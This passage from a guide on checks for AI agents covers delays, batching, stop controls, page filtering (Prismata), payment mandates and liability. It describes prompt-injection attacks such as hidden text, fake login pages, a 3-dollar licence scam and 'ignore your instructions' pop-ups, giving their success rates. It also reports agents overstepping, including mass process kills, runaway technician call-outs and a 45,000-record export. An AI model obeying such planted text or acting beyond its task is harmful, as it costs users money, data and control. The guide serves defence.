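
Railway's delay falls between the two. Administrators receive an email, and the deletion goes ahead after 48 hours unless someone cancels it. A customer who is away for a long weekend could still lose the data. A blocking request would protect the data until the customer got back, but it would also hold up deletions the customer wanted.

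An agent that waits for the user's answers takes up the user's attention. Anthropic writes that permission requests require programmers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At ten seconds each, 200 requests take about 33 minutes, spread over 200 interruptions, and people pay less attention as the requests add up.

The agent can lose much more time than the user. If the user takes two minutes on average to notice and answer each request, 200 requests leave the agent idle for 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. The user can shorten the wait by staying at the screen, but then they have to give up other activities.

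A machine reviewer can block an action without waiting for a person. In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of programs running on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode, the machine reviewer, flagged the commands before they ran. If an engineer had only been notified, they would have had to stop commands that were already running.

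### Ways to gain time

When an agent repeats a harmful action, even a late stop can limit the damage. If it does r harmful things per minute, the damage before it stops is:

damage = r × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes 50 emails a minute. The user needs one minute to notice and decide to stop it, and another three to make it stop, so they lose 200 emails. The table shows how different measures would affect the outcome for that inbox and for a database that one command can delete in nine seconds.

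| Measure | Emails lost | Database |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Lost |
| Hold each deletion for 48 hours | None, if the user cancels in time | Saved, if the user cancels in time |
| Collect deletions into one list for approval | None, if the user rejects the list | Saved, if the user spots it on the list |
| Limit the agent to 10 deletions a minute | 40 | Lost |
| Delete 20 emails, then wait for approval | 20 | Lost |
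| Provide a stop control that works in 5 seconds | 54 | Lost |

A **set delay** works for both, provided that someone finds out in time. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes software that schedules a deletion, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours for a signal to cancel. If the signal comes, the software restores the volume. Otherwise, it deletes the data. If the process breaks down, the software clears the scheduled deletion and reports the failure, so a fault isn't treated as permission to delete.

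The alert has to reach someone through a channel the agent doesn't control. An email warning is little use if the agent is deleting the messages in that mailbox. The delay must also apply to every way of requesting the action. In the code that Abdelwahab published, a request that didn't ask for a delay deleted the volume immediately. A delay doesn't suit an urgent action, such as buying the last seats on a flight.

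**Batching** replaces many interruptions with one. Railway's dashboard can collect changes to a project in a list, and none take effect until the user deploys them. The user can remove individual changes first. Grouping 200 actions into ten lists of 20 would interrupt someone ten times instead of 200, but they would still have as much to read and could easily miss one bad action among 19 good ones.

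**Rate limits** slow down repeated harm. Crane complains that Railway had no rate limit on destructive operations, but a limit wouldn't have saved his database, because the agent needed only one call. Limiting what is at stake makes more sense than counting actions. A daily ceiling on the value of transfers might have stopped most of the AIXBT theft, while a limit of two transfers an hour might have allowed all of it.

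In a **staged release**, an agent first acts on a small part of its target. An agent told to restart 2,000 pods could begin with ten and continue only if they came back up. This works only if errors appear early. If the first 20 emails an agent deletes are advertisements, the user may approve the rest without learning that the agent has misunderstood the task.

A **stop control outside the conversation** shortens the time to stop but does not change the window. It can end the agent's processes or withdraw its access keys even if the model has lost or misread its instructions. In the inbox example, it saves nearly three-quarters of the emails the user would otherwise lose. Most of the remaining loss happens before the user presses the button.

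The control also has to cancel work the agent has already handed to others. Wang and colleagues describe an Australian telecommunications company whose incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Shutting down the bot would have prevented further call-outs, but someone still had to turn back the technicians already on the road.

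## Which checks suit browsing, paying and disclosing

Browsing, paying and disclosing carry different risks, so a check that works well for one can be useless for another. While browsing, an agent may read a hostile page that looks normal to anyone watching. Before a payment, the user can read the total and the payee, and may still get a refund afterwards. If the agent sends a passport scan to a stranger, nobody can get it back.

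### Browsing

Reading a page rarely does damage by itself, and a user can discard a bad search result. The danger is that something on the page will affect a later payment or message. A person can't catch most planted instructions at this stage because browsers don't display them. The first visible sign is usually the agent already following the instruction, for example by opening an account page during a search for hotels.

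The early checks therefore have to be automatic. A browser could hide from the agent any text it hides from people. This would have removed nearly all the planted instructions whose visibility Khodayari and colleagues could determine. But attackers could switch to visible text, and some hidden text is useful, such as the button descriptions that screen readers use.

Limiting which sites an agent may combine in one task protects the user even if the filter fails. An attacker who plants an instruction on a web page can steal a passport scan from the user's mailbox only if the same agent can read that page, open the mailbox and send something out. To prevent this, one agent could compare hotels without access to the mailbox, then pass only the chosen hotel's name, the dates and the price to a second agent that has access. The second agent would never see the planted instruction.

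*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) mentions existing defences that make a whole site read-only, so the agent can't click or type anything there. This suits a news site, but a shop often puts strangers' reviews and its own order button on the same page. Prismata, a system developed at the University of California, Berkeley, sets limits within the page instead.

Browsers store a page as a tree, in which each button sits inside a series of containers. To decide whether the agent may press a button, Prismata gives a language model only the user's task, the button's text and the containers around it. Suppose the user wants to order a bow tie, and a review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The review is on a different branch from the account settings button, so Prismata leaves it out of the model's input for that button. The model classifies account settings as unnecessary for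 ordering a bow tie, and Prismata disables the button.

A stranger's text sometimes lies on the path to a button, so Prismata also works down the tree from the top, looking for signs of such text, like a "Reviews" heading, before it reveals the text underneath. It removes strangers' text that the task doesn't need and makes the rest read-only. Ordinary code then rejects any click on a disabled element, regardless of what the agent has read.

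Villa and Tan used language models to label 5,664 real pages and found 90,408 places with text that the sites' developers hadn't written. Only 1,086 of these contained something an agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier warning sign for Prismata to detect.

They then tested an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini in simulated shops, forums and other sites, with pop-ups designed to lure it to a malicious website. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking a link. The table gives averages over three runs.

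| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | Attack success with Prismata | Task success without Prismata | Task success with Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |
| Offers a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Claims the task is complete | 92.5% | 0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Tells the agent to ignore its instructions | 100% | 0% | 0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |

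Attacks that adapted to the defence also failed every time in a separate test. When there was no attack, the agent completed about one-ninth fewer tasks with Prismata than without it. The agent wasn't very capable to begin with, so the reduction could be different for a stronger one.

These tests favoured Prismata because no task required the pop-up, so the software could remove it, but an agent comparing hotels has to read the listings. Villa and Tan also exclude attacks that stay within what the task allows, such as fake reviews, and Prismata doesn't examine images. In the hotel booking, the user has asked the agent to send a passport scan, so Prismata would leave the send button enabled, and a false address from a listing could still end up in the draft.

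### Handing the login back to the user

An agent that isn't signed in can't change a password, read private messages or use a saved card, whatever instructions it finds. Many tasks need a login only near the end. For example, people can usually compare hotels without an account.

In a login handover, the user takes over at the login page, as Operator's users did, so the agent never sees the password. The agent can still reach everything in the account afterwards, so it makes sense for the user to sign in to one site at a time, as late as possible, and to sign out when the task ends.

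A misled agent may also bring the user to a fake login page. The security company Zscaler found a website impersonating DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, with hidden text that described the fake as the official site. When Zscaler gave 26 models the real site for comparison, none accepted the fake as genuine. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. A user can avoid the fake page by opening the login page from a bookmark. A passkey, a cryptographic key unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, also helps because it works only on the site it was created for.

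### Tying a payment to an amount and a payee

A payment has specific details that the user can check. In an August survey by the payments company NMI, 60 percent of respondents worried that an agent would overspend and 58 percent that it would buy the wrong item, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). If the user reads it, an approval request that shows the item, the final total and the payee addresses both worries.

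The European Union's rules on strong customer authentication already require something similar for many online payments. The payer has to prove their identity in two independent ways, for instance with a phone they own and a fingerprint. The payment provider must also show them the amount and the payee, and the approval becomes invalid if either changes afterwards.

An agent approved to pay one hotel 260 dollars couldn't use that approval to pay someone else or to pay 315 dollars. But the rules can't protect a user who approves 315 dollars without noticing that it includes breakfast, because a fingerprint proves only who approved the payment.

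Visa describes a similar arrangement for agents. A cardholder chooses a pair of shoes with an agent's help and approves the purchase with a passkey. The agent receives payment credentials that work only for that amount and shop, and Visa checks that the shop's charge matches them. Unlike a saved card number, these credentials can't be reused elsewhere.

In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents had started buying from independent merchants in Europe, including the travel site lastminute.com. More than 30 card issuers took part, and passkeys secured every purchase.

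### Mandates for users who stay and users who leave

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sets technical rules for proving that a user authorised an agent's purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two signed records called mandates. The shop verifies the Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy. The companies handling the payment verify the Payment Mandate, which covers whom the agent may pay and how much.

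AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase with the user present:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the order.
2. The agent passes the details to a trusted screen, which must run on ordinary software without a language model.
3. The user reads and approves the details, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted screen signs both mandates.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the purchase.
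5. The shop compares the Checkout Mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates include a code calculated from the shop's signed order, so if the order changed later, it would no longer match the code. This would have helped when Operator reported the wrong total for the eggs, because a mandate for $19.68 doesn't authorise a charge of $31.43.

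A user who won't be present for the purchase signs limits instead of a finished order. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the limits can include a list of payees, a range for the amount, a total budget for repeated payments and a range of dates. In one example, the agent may spend up to 200 dollars at a single named shop within an hour, and it spends 199 dollars there.

When the user is absent, the agent signs the final mandates with its own key, and the shop and payment companies check them against limits the user set in advance. If a limit leaves doubt about the purchase, the shop can return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

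The limits protect the user only on the terms they specify, so a mandate for "one night, under 300 dollars" would let the agent book a hotel an hour from the station. The user can't name the hotel as the payee before the agent has chosen it, but they could restrict payments to a booking site they trust.

AP2 also works only if the shop and the payment companies take part. An agent can still pay with a saved card at an ordinary checkout without a mandate, so the user still has to prevent the agent from accessing saved cards.

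Other card networks are building similar records. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) describes Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google. It links the cardholder's identity, instructions and resulting purchase in a tamper-resistant record. If the user was present, the record shows that they approved the cart. If the agent acted more independently, the shop can use the record to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

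Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that is using them to develop common standards for purchases by agents.

American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence on 13 October. The customer approves instructions such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential tied to those instructions. No live service had integrated the framework by then, according to ABC Money.

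### Why a spending limit doesn't stop a three-dollar scam

Zscaler's other case was a website posing as documentation for programming software. Hidden text on the page presented a 3-dollar licence key as a routine requirement. Zscaler sent a programming assistant with a payment tool to the site, running it on each of the 26 models. The assistant's instructions didn't mention buying anything, but it paid when running on four of the models: two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

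The researchers gave the agent no spending limit, but any limit high enough for a hotel room or a pair of shoes would also allow a 3-dollar payment. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that attackers may have chosen amounts of 1 to 5 dollars to stay under agents' limits and avoid fraud alerts. It's unclear whether the scam has worked on real agents. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amounts the site requested.

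European banks may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to 30 euros, as long as they cap the number or the total value of payments exempted in a row.

A total budget limits how much the user can lose, but a budget of 300 dollars would still cover 100 of these payments. A list of allowed payees works better because it would block payments of any size to the attacker. Another option is to require the user's approval for the first payment to each new payee, which would produce few requests for most people. They would have to read those requests carefully, though, because the site also showed its payment request openly to human visitors.

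The safest choice for a programming assistant is to give it no way to pay. If the user later needs to buy something, they can authorise that one purchase.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, what a user can recover from a mistaken purchase depends partly on how the agent paid. The table summarises the legal analysis in Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*.

| Payment | How the law treats it | Who usually bears the loss |
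|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's bank account, including by debit card | Presumed authorised if the consumer gave the agent their credentials, even if it exceeded their wishes | The consumer |
| Consumer credit card | Authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed | The merchant, if the dispute succeeds |
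| Business payment or wire transfer | Generally binding if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |

The bank's position changes if it broke its own security procedures, or if the user has told it that the agent no longer has permission. When something goes wrong, users should therefore notify the bank as well as disconnect the agent.

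A credit card dispute can shift the loss to a company that did nothing wrong. The columnist whose agent bought eggs might have refused the delivery and disputed the charge. The grocery service would then have paid for a mistake by OpenAI's agent.

The law is less clear about whether the user can recover money from the agent's provider. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books connecting flights one hour apart, although the passenger has to clear customs and recheck their bags. The booking meets every condition the user stated, but the user could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. A court would have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

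Greenwood sees even more uncertainty in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, writing that no definitive ruling settles who is responsible for a mistaken purchase. If the agent only recommends a product and the consumer buys it, the usual rules apply.

Signed mandates would give both sides better evidence in a dispute. AP2's mandates and receipts are meant to establish what each party saw, but the procedure for resolving disputes is left to others. The evidence can also count against the user. For example, if a user signed a limit of 300 dollars and received a terrible room for 290, the mandate is evidence that they consented.

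American Express plans to cover some of these losses. Under the terms in its *The next generation of commerce*, it will cover US cards when a registered agent has sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions and then departed from them. The customer has to try to return the purchase first. Claims may fail if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. A customer who set a 300-dollar limit could be covered if the agent booked a hotel for 315 dollars, but probably not if the hotel was just disappointing.

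Kiplinger lists American Express as the only credit card provider currently offering such protection, but according to the company's page, the protection will begin "in the future". Until then, customers have to rely on ordinary disputes.

Kiplinger also passes on advice to give the agent a separate checking account with a small balance. That caps the loss, but the user gives up the stronger dispute rights of a credit card. The account suits small purchases, where the user can afford to lose the money. For a hotel room, a credit card with a confirmation for each purchase is probably better.

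### Disclosing

Users often can't spot a bad disclosure until they see the recipient or the attachment in a finished draft. The check has to come before the agent sends the draft, because the user can't take the information back afterwards.

On a web form, the check may have to come even earlier, because some pages transmit what visitors type before they press "submit". An agent should therefore ask before it enters personal data, as Claude's Chrome extension does for potentially sensitive information.

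An agent's request for approval must help the user decide, as well as come at the right time. Tang and colleagues built a website that demanded unnecessary personal data, and all four agents based on general-purpose models handed it over. Operator stopped to ask, but people overseeing it prevented the disclosure only half the time.

The personal details in the study were fictional, so participants may have protected them less carefully than their own. Skimming probably mattered too. Five participants said they skimmed pages for anything that stood out, and one of them had looked for signs of data collection and spotted none. In Yan's experiment, by contrast, most people refused a public post about their travels, perhaps because an obvious announcement is easier to object to than one more field on a form.

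A disclosure request should show the recipient, where the agent found the address, and each field to be shared, marking the fields the task doesn't need. For a hotel, it might show the guest's name and passport number as required and their phone number as optional. The agent can leave optional fields blank unless the user adds them.

Large exports need a different display because nobody can read every record. The collection by Wang and colleagues includes a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records while doing reconciliation, which means checking that sets of records agree. A request before the export could have shown the number of records, the fields in each one and the destination. Someone who expected a few dozen mismatched entries could have rejected the export immediately on seeing the number.

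A fixed cap on export size would have held the export back even if nobody was paying attention. Information-flow control's permitted-flow rule would also stop data from going to anyone not on the list of permitted readers, and auto mode's hard denies are meant to stop secrets from being sent to outsiders. Neither can reliably determine whether a new recipient is the right one.

An ordinary user can approve every disclosure of sensitive data because there are few. A company that sends thousands of customer messages a day would soon exhaust its reviewers this way. It can instead approve routine combinations of fields and recipients in advance, and ask a person only about new recipients, extra fields or unusually large exports.

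### Putting the checks together

Wang and colleagues observe that people who deploy agents often have to choose between letting them run until they finish and approving every step. They argue for controls between those extremes. The table shows one possible mixture.

| | Browsing | Paying | Disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First visible sign | Often nothing on the page; later, an odd move by the agent | The payee or total at checkout | The recipient, fields or attachments before sending |
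| Can the user undo it? | Usually, unless it has affected a later step | Sometimes, through a refund or dispute | No |
| Limits set in advance | **Main check:** filter pages, restrict sites and stay signed out | Restrict payees, cap the budget and withhold saved cards | Withhold unneeded documents and cap exports |
| Machine reviewer | Blocks moves outside the task | Flags purchases the user didn't request | Flags secrets and bulk exports, but may not recognise a wrong address |
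| Person at the moment of action | Signs in when necessary | **Main check:** confirms the item, payee and final total | **Main check:** confirms the recipient and every field |
| Review afterwards | Checks important facts against another source | Reads the receipt in time to cancel or dispute | Identifies whom to warn |

In the hotel booking, the check on the site is automatic. The agent compares hotels while signed out and without mailbox access, and a filter removes text that matches its background colour. If the filter misses the planted instruction, the agent still has no guest documents to send.

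The user then confirms the payment with a passkey. The confirmation request shows the hotel, the dates and the total from the hotel's own checkout. If a pre-ticked breakfast raises the price to 315 dollars, the payment exceeds the 300-dollar limit and can't go through, even if the user overlooks the added charge.

The user signs in to the mailbox only after paying, and the agent starts this stage with just the hotel's name, the dates and the booking number. It takes the hotel's email address from the receipt and drafts a message with one passport scan attached. Before sending it, the agent shows the user the full address, its source and the attachment. If the address looks doubtful, the user can phone the hotel, or decline to send the scan and show the passport on arrival.
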